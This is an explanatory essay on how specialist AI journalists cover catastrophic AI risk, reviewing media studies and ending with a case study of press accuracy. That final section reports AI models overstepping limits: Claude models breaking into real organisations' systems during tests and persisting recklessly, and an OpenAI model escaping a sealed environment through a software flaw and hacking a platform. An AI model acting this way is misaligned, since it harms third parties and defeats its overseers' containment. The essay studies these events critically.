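# Specialist AI journalism and its influence on public and policy understanding of advanced AI risk

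## Who are the specialist AI reporters, and how could they influence anyone?

Specialist AI journalism is reporting and commentary by journalists who mainly cover artificial intelligence. Some work at general newspapers, some work at technology outlets, and others publish on their own. Among other things, they write about whether the most capable AI systems could do harm on a very large scale, which few readers can investigate for themselves. The firms that build those systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold most of the evidence and largely choose what to release. Reporters therefore look well placed to shape what the public and politicians know. It is harder to show that they have done so, partly because most research measures all AI news, including stories by journalists who seldom write about the subject.

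### The people on the beat

General newsrooms employ beat reporters, who follow one field continuously. In mid-2026 the Christian Science Monitor made Aaron Glantz its AI bureau chief, and the Wall Street Journal hired Anissa Gardizy to cover cloud computing and AI infrastructure, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, is also the lead author of its newsletter Eye on AI.

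Technology outlets divide the field more finely. At The Information, a subscription publication about the technology business, Erin Woo mainly covers OpenAI (Roush, *The Information’s Woo moves to the OpenAI beat*, 2026), and Cory Weinberg covers Anthropic.

Other specialists write independent newsletters. Casey Newton says his newsletter, Platformer, has more than 200,000 weekly readers. Sharon Goldman left Fortune in 2026 to start Ground Level AI. Jasmine Sun writes a newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley culture and has joined The Atlantic as a contributing writer, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026).

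Columnists and podcasters mix reporting with argument. The best known is probably Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times until 2026. He now writes for The Atlantic and, with Newton, hosts Machine Gods, a twice-weekly AI podcast made with the broadcaster NPR. Ed Zitron, who hosts the podcast Better Offline, is far more hostile to the industry. He also works in public relations, so a strict definition of "journalist" might exclude him.

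These categories describe jobs more than people. Newton holds two of the jobs at once, Goldman went from a magazine to a newsletter, and Gardizy came to the Journal from The Information. All of the examples are American, as are the companies they mostly write about.

### How AI became a beat

Until late 2022, news outlets mostly covered AI as a small part of general technology reporting. Cade Metz, who covered it for the New York Times, told The Objective that when ChatGPT appeared he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the paper. OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022, and it had more than a million users within days. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, which drew on databases of online and television news, found that online coverage rose steeply only in January and February 2023. Television stations began to run chatbot stories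 almost daily at about the same time.

Newsrooms then hired AI specialists. Bloomberg appointed an editor to run its expanding AI coverage and a reporter for AI ethics and policy, according to Matter, a public relations firm. Existing programmes also turned to AI. Hard Fork, the podcast that Roose and Newton made for the New York Times, began in 2022 as a general technology show and shifted to AI as the industry boomed, according to *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026). By August 2026 even Variety, the entertainment trade paper, had a dedicated AI reporter, according to *As AI advances, journalists face hard questions to ask big tech* (Bangura and Coburn, 2026). Philanthropic fellowships have paid for some additional posts.

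Since then the beat has been splitting into narrower ones. In August 2025 The Information assigned both OpenAI and Anthropic to one reporter, Sri Muppidi, as Roush reported in *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information* (2025). Less than a year later it had a reporter for each. In June 2026 The New York Times advertised for a correspondent to cover only those two companies. According to the advert, which Roush reprinted in *NY Times seeks a reporter to cover artificial intelligence* (2026), the job is on the business desk and calls for experience of reporting on companies. The advert lists dealmaking, geopolitics, national security and Wall Street among the areas where the companies have power, but it does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". A journalist can therefore cover AI full time and write about catastrophe only occasionally.

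### The risks in question

Advanced AI risk is the danger of very large harm from highly capable AI systems. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a weapon, from accidents, or from people losing the ability to direct or stop a system. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the narrower possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An epidemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

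Immediate harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss or harm to children. They differ from advanced AI risk partly in scale. A criminal who uses AI to break into one hospital's computers causes an immediate harm, but the same method used on every hospital in a country could cause a catastrophe. How researchers define advanced AI risk also affects how much news coverage of it they count, because a search for the word "extinction" would miss a story about the hospital attacks.

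### Four routes to influence

The first proposed route is agenda-setting, the influence of news on which issues people and politicians think are important. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked each what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political information. The prominence of the main issues in the news correlated with their importance to voters at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

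That number is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), and the study compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it could not show that any individual had learned priorities from the news. But McCombs and Shaw did test one rival explanation, that voters attended only to news about their own candidate. If so, voters' priorities should have matched that news best, but in 18 of 24 comparisons they were closer to the news as a whole.

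Applied to AI, the theory predicts that if catastrophic risk gets more stories, and more prominent ones, more people will name it as an important problem. It does not predict whether they will believe the danger is real or want a particular law. McCombs and Shaw thought the evidence that the media change attitudes during a campaign was far from conclusive. The effect should be largest on subjects people know only from the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) treats AI as such a subject because it is a novel technology of which ordinary citizens have little personal experience. That description now fits catastrophic risk better than it fits chatbots, which people can try for themselves.

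Agendas also rank issues, and attention is limited. The distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms, is essentially a claim about agenda-setting.

Framing is how a story presents its subject once it has the reader's attention. Most later work uses the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame may do all four or only some. Entman's main illustration was an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the cautious programme would "save 200", 72% chose it, but 22% did when the same outcome was described as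 400 deaths.

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One reporter treats this as a matter of public safety, with the company as the source of the danger and regulation as the remedy. Another treats it as marketing that exaggerates the product's power, with public scepticism as the remedy. Both stories may be factually correct, but framing theory predicts that their readers will come away with different views of what the problem is and who should fix it. It also predicts that omissions affect those views. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news largely confined the debate to war now or sanctions first, leaving out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. If AI coverage offered only a choice between racing ahead and light regulation, a proposal to halt development would have trouble finding supporters, whatever its merits.

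The two theories have grown closer. Agenda-setting research first studied the prominence of issues and later included the attributes that journalists attach to them, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described. The older distinction is still useful for AI because the amount of coverage and its slant can change independently.

Specialists have no obvious advantage in either process, because both depend on a large body of coverage, much of it by people without an AI beat. A specialist might still influence that coverage indirectly. McCombs and Shaw thought that newspapers and broadcasters agreed on the major stories of 1968 partly because they relied on the same wire services, and a scoop in The Information could likewise prompt stories in papers with far more readers. This is plausible, but it would take a study of who picks up whose stories to show how often it happens.

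The case for specialists looks stronger for disclosure, the publication of facts that a company or government had hidden or that nobody had put together. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. Those harms were immediate, and reporters could find the victims. Evidence about advanced AI risk is more often held inside companies, and getting it out takes time. At a panel summarised in Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described the slow work of developing sources, often among the industry's lowest-paid workers, such as the people who label data. A reporter who covers AI for only a week cannot do that. Judging whether such investigations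 have influenced companies or governments requires case histories.

Lastly, reporters can influence readers through their choice of experts. Readers cannot judge a claim about loss of control directly, so they rely heavily on the people a reporter chooses to consult. Research summarised in Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found that a third of the distinct sources in British AI coverage from 2018 came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. That research covered AI news in general, before ChatGPT, and the figure may not hold for specialist reporters today.

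The specialists disagree about how to treat such sources. Sun wants more reporters to live in San Francisco, and told The Objective that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believes his predictions of huge job losses, though he may be wrong. Zitron thinks the companies have an incentive to mislead and that good reporting looks past their marketing. Metz thinks reporters should travel, because people in Toronto, Europe or China see the technology differently. If an AI executive warned of catastrophe, Sun would present the warning as a sincere belief, while Zitron would treat it as a sales pitch.

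### Events and coverage move together

McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlation did not prove the press had influenced voters, since both might have been responding to the same events. They replied that few voters saw a candidate in person or could follow the campaign from day to day except through the press. That was a fair answer in 1968, but it is weaker for AI, because people use the products and executives address the public directly on social media. According to Aspen Digital, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2026 found that social media and video had overtaken publishers' own platforms as the world's top source of news.

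Early 2023 shows how hard it is to isolate the influence of specialist reporters. The surge in coverage that Columbia Journalism Review measured came as Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine Bing, Google announced a rival, and the media company BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content. In February, Roose published a two-hour conversation with the Bing chatbot, under a headline that quoted its line about wanting to be alive. Roose's website credits the conversation with sparking a global debate about AI safety. It may have done so, but millions of people were trying chatbots in the same weeks, and warnings from prominent scientists soon followed. A rise in public worry that spring would have had several possible causes, and we could not tell from the order of events which one was responsible. Public interest may also drive coverage, since newsrooms that depend on web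 traffic will write more about whatever readers are already searching for.

Randomising when articles are published is the cleanest way to separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events it covers. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this with real news in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets. In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on an agreed subject, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. The articles avoided breaking news, so events could not determine the timing. Publication raised the number of Twitter posts in the broad policy area by about 63% of a normal day's volume, spread over the week. This is strong evidence that journalism by itself can start public discussion. However, the policy areas included immigration,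 climate and jobs but not AI, and the study measured how much people posted, not how their opinions changed. It also excluded stories tied to events such as launches and resignations, which dominate AI news.

No one has run such an experiment on AI reporters, which leaves four less complete kinds of evidence. One is content analysis, the systematic coding of many news items, which can establish what the coverage contains but not what readers took from it. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience. Samples also tend to miss the specialists. Allaham and colleagues limited theirs to national news outlets and could retrieve the text of only about 26% of the 163,314 articles they had selected, with paywalls among the main reasons. A sample collected this way can easily miss a subscription site like The Information or a newsletter on Substack.

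In survey experiments, researchers show randomly assigned groups different material and compare their answers, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the material caused it. These experiments don't show whether people would have read the story on their own or, unless the researchers follow up later, whether the change lasts. Polls measure what a population believes at a given date. Repeated with the same wording, they can reveal a trend, and it is also informative if opinion doesn't change after months of heavy coverage, but polls alone can't show what caused a result.

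Case histories come closest to showing influence on decisions. A case is most persuasive when a story revealed a fact that outsiders did not know, and an official or a company cited the story when acting. It is weaker if the decision was already under way, or if a lawsuit, a leak on social media or a rival's announcement came in the same week. The sample is also skewed, because people write up investigations that led to a hearing or a resignation and seldom write up stories that changed nothing.

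## How much AI news concerns catastrophic risk, and whose views does it carry?

Catastrophic risk takes up a small part of AI news. The best estimate of its share comes from a 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, who retrieved 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles describing effects of AI on people or society and to summarise each negative effect. The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers settled on a set of categories by labelling 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the summaries into those categories.

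| Risk category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, financial instability, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse imagery, harassment, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
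| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI that acts against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for hardware | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six. It made up an even smaller share of the whole collection, about 1,180 of 42,853 articles, or 2.8%. The share among stories that are really about AI is probably higher, because the researchers searched by keyword and will have picked up articles that mention AI only in passing.

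Neither number exactly measures the share of coverage that concerns catastrophic risk. GPT-4o put each harm in a single category, and content safety includes chatbots that explain how to build chemical or biological weapons. A story about a model that could help a terrorist start a pandemic might therefore not count as existential. An article with one sentence about extinction counted as much as one entirely about extinction, so the method doesn't measure prominence, which also matters for agenda-setting.

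The ranking also depends on which categories the researchers left out. They began with twelve and kept the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the harms that the human coders had found. They dropped system failures and AI governance, among others, so existential risk could rank lower on a complete list. When they checked the model's labels against their own, about 15% of the summaries were in a plainly wrong category. The method supports little more precision than "roughly one in fourteen articles that report a harm."

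Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for such errors to explain. Societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones and were the largest category in every region. Existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% each, and the least in Africa.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Right-leaning outlets write about existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones. In the 27-country sample, it appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles that reported harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. The figure was 23.1% among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but the sample contained very few such outlets.

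Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at the American split. They collected articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period and found 12,385 that reported a harm. GPT-4o again did the classifying, this time with the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. They then grouped 7,893 American articles by the outlet's political lean, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

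Right-leaning American outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms less often than left-leaning ones (25.7% of articles against 36.7%). They more often covered malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). In that last category, the two groups covered different grievances. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

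The MIT list includes existential risk under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" rather than giving it a separate category. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, but it also covers ordinary unreliability, so the figure greatly overstates the share of AI news about catastrophe. Within the category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak guardrails and systems that were not robust, and right-leaning outlets about extinction and loss of control.

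This fits the 9.1% and 6.8% from the larger sample, but it is weak confirmation because the two studies have the same authors, cover the same period and use mostly the same method, and their samples probably overlap. The researchers in the American study gave examples of the contrast over extinction but did not count it, and they did not try to explain the difference. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets.

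### A cautious press before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal that had AI as a central topic. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 variables, including whether benefits or costs dominated and whom the reporter cited.

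Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The articles were cautious mostly in their language. Few made grand claims for AI, and more expressed disappointment that it had fallen short of earlier promises. Over half mentioned its technical shortcomings. Ninety percent focused on the present, but the articles that compared it with the future mostly expected improvement.

Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. About 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, and five raised the fear of mass job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic.

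Costs dominated in half of the Washington Post's articles and 43% of the New York Times's, but only 27% of the Wall Street Journal's. The Journal, a business newspaper, published almost half of the sample, so it accounts for much of the overall balance towards benefits. It hyped AI no more than the other two papers did, and some of its articles were entirely about how others had exaggerated AI.

Reading whole articles by hand is more trustworthy than classifying them with a language model, but it is slower, so the sample is narrow. Vicsek and colleagues also chose a year when the newspapers were publishing less about AI than at their 2019 peak. Coverage surged in 2023, and we can't assume that it stayed as cautious.

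João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also coverage of a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens whose outcome was open. They call this "mediated technological drama". All three papers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

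This can be consistent with the near-absence of existential risk in the American dailies, because the later sample includes ten months after ChatGPT, and a theme can recur in a newspaper while appearing in a small fraction of its articles. Alarming stories about AI can still leave readers thinking that nobody could stop it, and Magalhães's own complaint was that the papers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which suited the large technology companies. He thinks they should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it.

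### More warnings after ChatGPT

The strongest evidence of a change in late 2022 comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). Its dataset contains 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, published between six months before ChatGPT's launch and six months after it. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842.

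They studied the wording by running software over 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The software labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the roles within it. In "artists warn against AI images", for instance, it would mark a warning, with artists as the speaker and AI images as the topic. After the launch, the relative frequency of warnings tripled, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

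Software of this kind can't detect whether a sentence presents AI as the danger or the remedy, so two people also read 400 sentences with danger-related labels, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase concerned specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

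That last category would include talk of extinction, but also vague references to "the risks of AI", so the doubling is an upper limit on how much existential language there was. The readers also saw only sentences already picked for their danger-related wording. The doubling does not conflict with existential risk appearing in 7% of articles that report a harm.

This shift may not reflect a change in how journalists wrote, for two reasons. First, the mix of outlets changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch, and the five Indian sites had also published very little by then, so part of the shift may come from new outlets entering the coverage, with no change in tone at the old ones. Second, quoted warnings add to the count even when the reporter doesn't share the alarm. Labels for quoted statements and for people in leadership positions also became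 more common, and Ryazanov and colleagues infer that experts and political leaders had become more central to the coverage. If prominent people issued more warnings that spring, accurate reporting would have contained more of them.

Even a small share of such a large total can amount to many stories. If the share of articles about existential risk had stayed the same, readers would still have seen six times as many of them after ChatGPT's release.

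How alarming the coverage seems also depends on which region's coverage it is compared with. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the implied lesson and tone of 8,924 AI articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were the most likely to carry a lesson of caution, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation". About 33% were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

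Unlike the other researchers, Piper and Pearman also analysed 4,000 articles from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI. In North America 41% of these were negative, so coverage of AI there was less negative than coverage of other subjects. Once they allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Most of the apparent special anxiety about AI in American and Canadian news therefore seems to reflect the region's usual way of reporting. The study's definition of "caution" includes ethics, regulation and bias as well as catastrophe, so it can't show whether extinction stories follow the same pattern.

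### Industry voices and positive stories

Older research found more positive coverage of AI. In 2023 Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies of AI in the media. Nielsen reports that most of these studies found a steep rise in coverage, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The German research centre CAIS reached much the same conclusion in a factsheet on studies from before ChatGPT.

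Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, uses this review to argue that coverage as a whole follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value, which feeds the hype. He accepts that some outlets run sensational stories about killer robots. His main evidence is the Reuters Institute's British research from 2018, in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. He also cites Canadian researchers who found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted very few critics.

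More recent research also found that news coverage of AI relies heavily on industry sources. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also noticed that the paper called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The 67% is about double the industry share in the British research, but the two figures come from different countries and count different things, and Barakat does not give the number of articles.

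Academics made up about 17% of sources in the British research. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* followed this up by tracking news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and in the United States. Ryazanov and colleagues report that ten scholars received 70% of the mentions in each country, and that only 6% of the experts in the sample were women. When so few academics speak for a field, coverage could change noticeably if one or two of them changed their minds about a danger.

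Journalists can quote a company without believing it, though, and Vicsek and colleagues have the most useful evidence on this. They recorded whether each article cited people invested in the AI product under discussion, counting both company staff and university researchers who were building the system as invested.

Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the technology, 46% of the 115 that also cited other sources, and 12% of the 41 that cited no one with a stake. This supports the view that sources influence how a story is framed. University researchers are not automatically independent, since many of them were describing their own inventions.

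A story's subject could account for both its sources and its tone, so the difference does not prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a new medical tool will naturally quote its developers and mention its benefits, while a reporter covering a biased policing system will quote the people it harmed.

Even among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, costs dominated in 21%, because the reporters added their own doubts. The share was 38% in the New York Times but only 7% in the Wall Street Journal. Reliance on developers alone was also less common than Nielsen's account might suggest. Four-fifths of all the articles cited somebody with a stake in the product, but only a quarter cited nobody else.

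The focus on costs was strongest in articles that quoted other kinds of people. Costs dominated in 56% of articles that quoted a former company employee, 63% of those that quoted a politician or official, and seven of the eight that quoted an activist.

None of these counts measures who speaks about catastrophe, because researchers usually code a source's employer and not the source's opinion. Dario Amodei counts as an industry source whether he promotes a product or warns that AI could kill people, so a newspaper could take two-thirds of its quotations from technology companies and still carry many warnings of disaster. A high share of industry sources is consistent with the charge that the press spreads company marketing, but it doesn't show whether that marketing plays the danger up or down.

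### How these findings fit together

The studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest, because they classify the same coverage in different ways. For example, a newspaper might report that a hospital has bought software for reading scans. The developer says it will save money, and a doctor warns that it could miss tumours. A researcher in the tradition Brause reviewed would probably call this positive, economic coverage. Vicsek and colleagues might code it as mostly about benefits, but without hype, because nobody claims the software is revolutionary. Ryazanov and colleagues' software would detect a warning. Nielsen could cite it as a story built around an industry product. It would not count as coverage of existential risk.

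Much of the trouble is that researchers define "hype" differently. Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagant optimism and a rise in the amount of coverage, so a long run of mildly favourable product stories does not qualify. Nielsen objects to unexamined claims, which can be modest. Other scholars also count exaggerated fear, which some call "doomsday hype". An executive's warning of extinction is hype under that broader definition but closer to the opposite under Vicsek and colleagues' narrower one, which they took from research on technological expectations that typically stresses enthusiasm. They note that leaving out doomsday hype mattered less because the articles they studied seldom mentioned existential risk. They say coverage after ChatGPT's release appears to have amplified such fears, but they did not measure this.

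Dates explain more of the disagreement. Nielsen acknowledges that the research he relies on mostly predates the boom in generative AI. Coverage was already changing before then. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found that reporting in two newspapers and two technology outlets became more critical between 2010 and 2021. So a review of studies from the 2010s could find positive coverage, a study of early 2023 could find frequent warnings, and both could be right. None of the samples described here runs past October 2024, so they miss two of the busiest years in AI news.

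The studies also sampled different outlets and articles. Ryazanov and colleagues chose popular free sites and left out the New York Times and the Washington Post. Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite papers. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues cover far more outlets but include only the articles their software could retrieve. A reader of the Daily Mail and a reader of the Wall Street Journal may have had very different impressions of AI in the same month.

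The evidence suggests that most AI news has been about products, business and immediate harms, and that its tone was favourable in the 2010s but grew more wary around the launch of ChatGPT. Existential risk became a familiar theme, though relatively few stories were about it.

### Specialists and other reporters

There seems to be no published study comparing what specialist AI reporters write about catastrophic risk with what their colleagues write. The closest is Nguyen and Hekman's analysis of 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The articles had 1,098 authors, but a handful of "A.I. alpha journalists" dominated the output. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times.

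Nguyen and Hekman also used software to score the tone of each article. The two technology outlets were slightly more positive, averaging 0.08 for Wired and 0.32 for Gizmodo, against −0.15 for the New York Times and −0.02 for the Guardian. This is weak evidence that specialists are softer on AI, because the differences are small next to the variation within each outlet, and Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the two newspapers' left-leaning politics might explain them. The study also compares publications rather than journalists, and Metz's articles appear in both groups. It searched for four risks, biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, and did not include catastrophe.

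There also seems to be no count of the sources reporters quote on existential risk in particular. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova set out to identify who promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat in the British press and whose voices are missing. She closely read selected articles from significant moments in the debate. This is a reasonable way to study how an argument works, but it can't show what proportion of quotations come from company executives, academics, campaigners or sceptics.

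These gaps matter because specialист coverage could plausibly differ from general coverage in either direction. Specialists depend on access to a few companies, which might make them reluctant to offend those companies, but they also know more former employees and independent researchers than general reporters do, which might make them harder to mislead. They may write about catastrophe more often because they follow the research, or less often because their editors want stories about deals and products. Existing data can't settle these questions, so it would be a mistake to apply the 7% figure or Nielsen's criticism to specialists as a group.

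The missing study would not be especially hard to do. Researchers could sort journalists by how much of their output concerns AI, then compare how specialists and others covered the same event, such as a company's announcement of a dangerous capability. They would need to record where each source worked and what the source said about the danger. The main obstacle is the data, because Ryazanov and colleagues' collection does not include journalists' names, and paywalls keep much of the specialists' work out of the large samples.

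## How accurate is the technical reporting?

Here, a story about an AI system's behaviour counts as accurate if it correctly states what the system did, under what conditions, how often, and what the researchers concluded. Counting topics and sources does not measure this. The conditions are easy to cut and often matter most. "A chatbot threatened an engineer" and "a chatbot threatened a fictional engineer in a test that left it one other option" could describe the same event, but only the second helps a reader judge the danger.

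A story can represent a document faithfully and still mislead, because the researchers may be mistaken or may work for the company whose product they are describing. So a reporter also has to find out whether the document is credible.

### The Claude break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from another machine on a practice network. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its prompts told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran them. One model took data from a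 company that shared a name with its fictional target. Another published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. A third got into an unrelated company's system and stopped once its written reasoning identified the target as real.

At the time, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. Six weeks later, it revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned in two ways. They showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in favour of carrying on) and recklessness (persisting with a task even when this could do harm).

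The fair test of the July stories is whether they reported the judgement Anthropic held then, since reporters could not have known what it would conclude in September. Four of the five reports in the table are from July: Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026); Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026), for Fortune; Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), for the Associated Press (AP); and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). The fifth, from September, is KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story on the website of a Utah broadcaster.

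| Report | Prompts described a simulation or ruled out internet access | The internet connection was a mistake | Anthropic's judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 30 | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Nolan (Fortune), July 31 | Included | Included | Included |
| Chan (AP), July 31 | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 31 | Omitted | Included | Omitted |
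| KSL (Reuters), September 9 | Omitted | Included | Included, along with the July label |

Only Nolan, a technology reporter on Fortune's AI team, included all three. The AP report gave the least detail. Chan wrote that the models received a fictional scenario and that the test environments should have been sealed off, but did not explain how a practice exercise had reached real companies. Agency reports are short, but this one included five paragraphs of comment from Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm. Gan said nobody should be surprised when an AI that chooses its own methods acts outside its intended scope. That may be true in general, but without the conditions it reads as the explanation of these incidents. The AP report also reached a wide audience because other outlets, including PBS and Fortune, republished it.

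### "Escape"

The most serious factual error in July was the claim that the Claude models had escaped. They used a connection that was already open, and Anthropic wrote that none of them had deliberately tried to escape. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that its own models did escape from a sealed test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

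Several journalists nevertheless reported the Claude incident as if it were a repeat of the OpenAI one. Nolan wrote in the first sentence that the models broke out of an isolated environment, but explained the misconfiguration correctly in later paragraphs. Fortune ran the AP text under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, which nothing in Chan's report supports. Alspach (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, for the trade publication CRN, writing that the models "managed to escape, the company said." Axios corrected its story, adding a note that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their testing environment.

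A model defeating a barrier is better evidence about whether people can contain such systems than a model using an open connection, which is mostly evidence about the people who left it open. Someone estimating the risk of losing control of AI should therefore be more alarmed by the OpenAI incident, at least on this point, but a reader of the "cage" headline could not have known that.

A third incident shows how easily reporters could confuse the ways in which models got online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This was the third similar story in about two weeks, but in the other two, models had got online by exploiting a flaw in one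 case and by accident in the other.

Two other mistakes were smaller and would not change anyone's view of the danger. Nolan wrote that none of the affected organisations had detected the break-ins, although Anthropic had reached only two of the three. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic had discovered the breaches only that week, but Anthropic had identified them the Friday before.

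### Faithful reports of a mistaken account

In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the systems they found were part of the exercise. Axios and Nolan repeated this claim. In September Anthropic withdrew it, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

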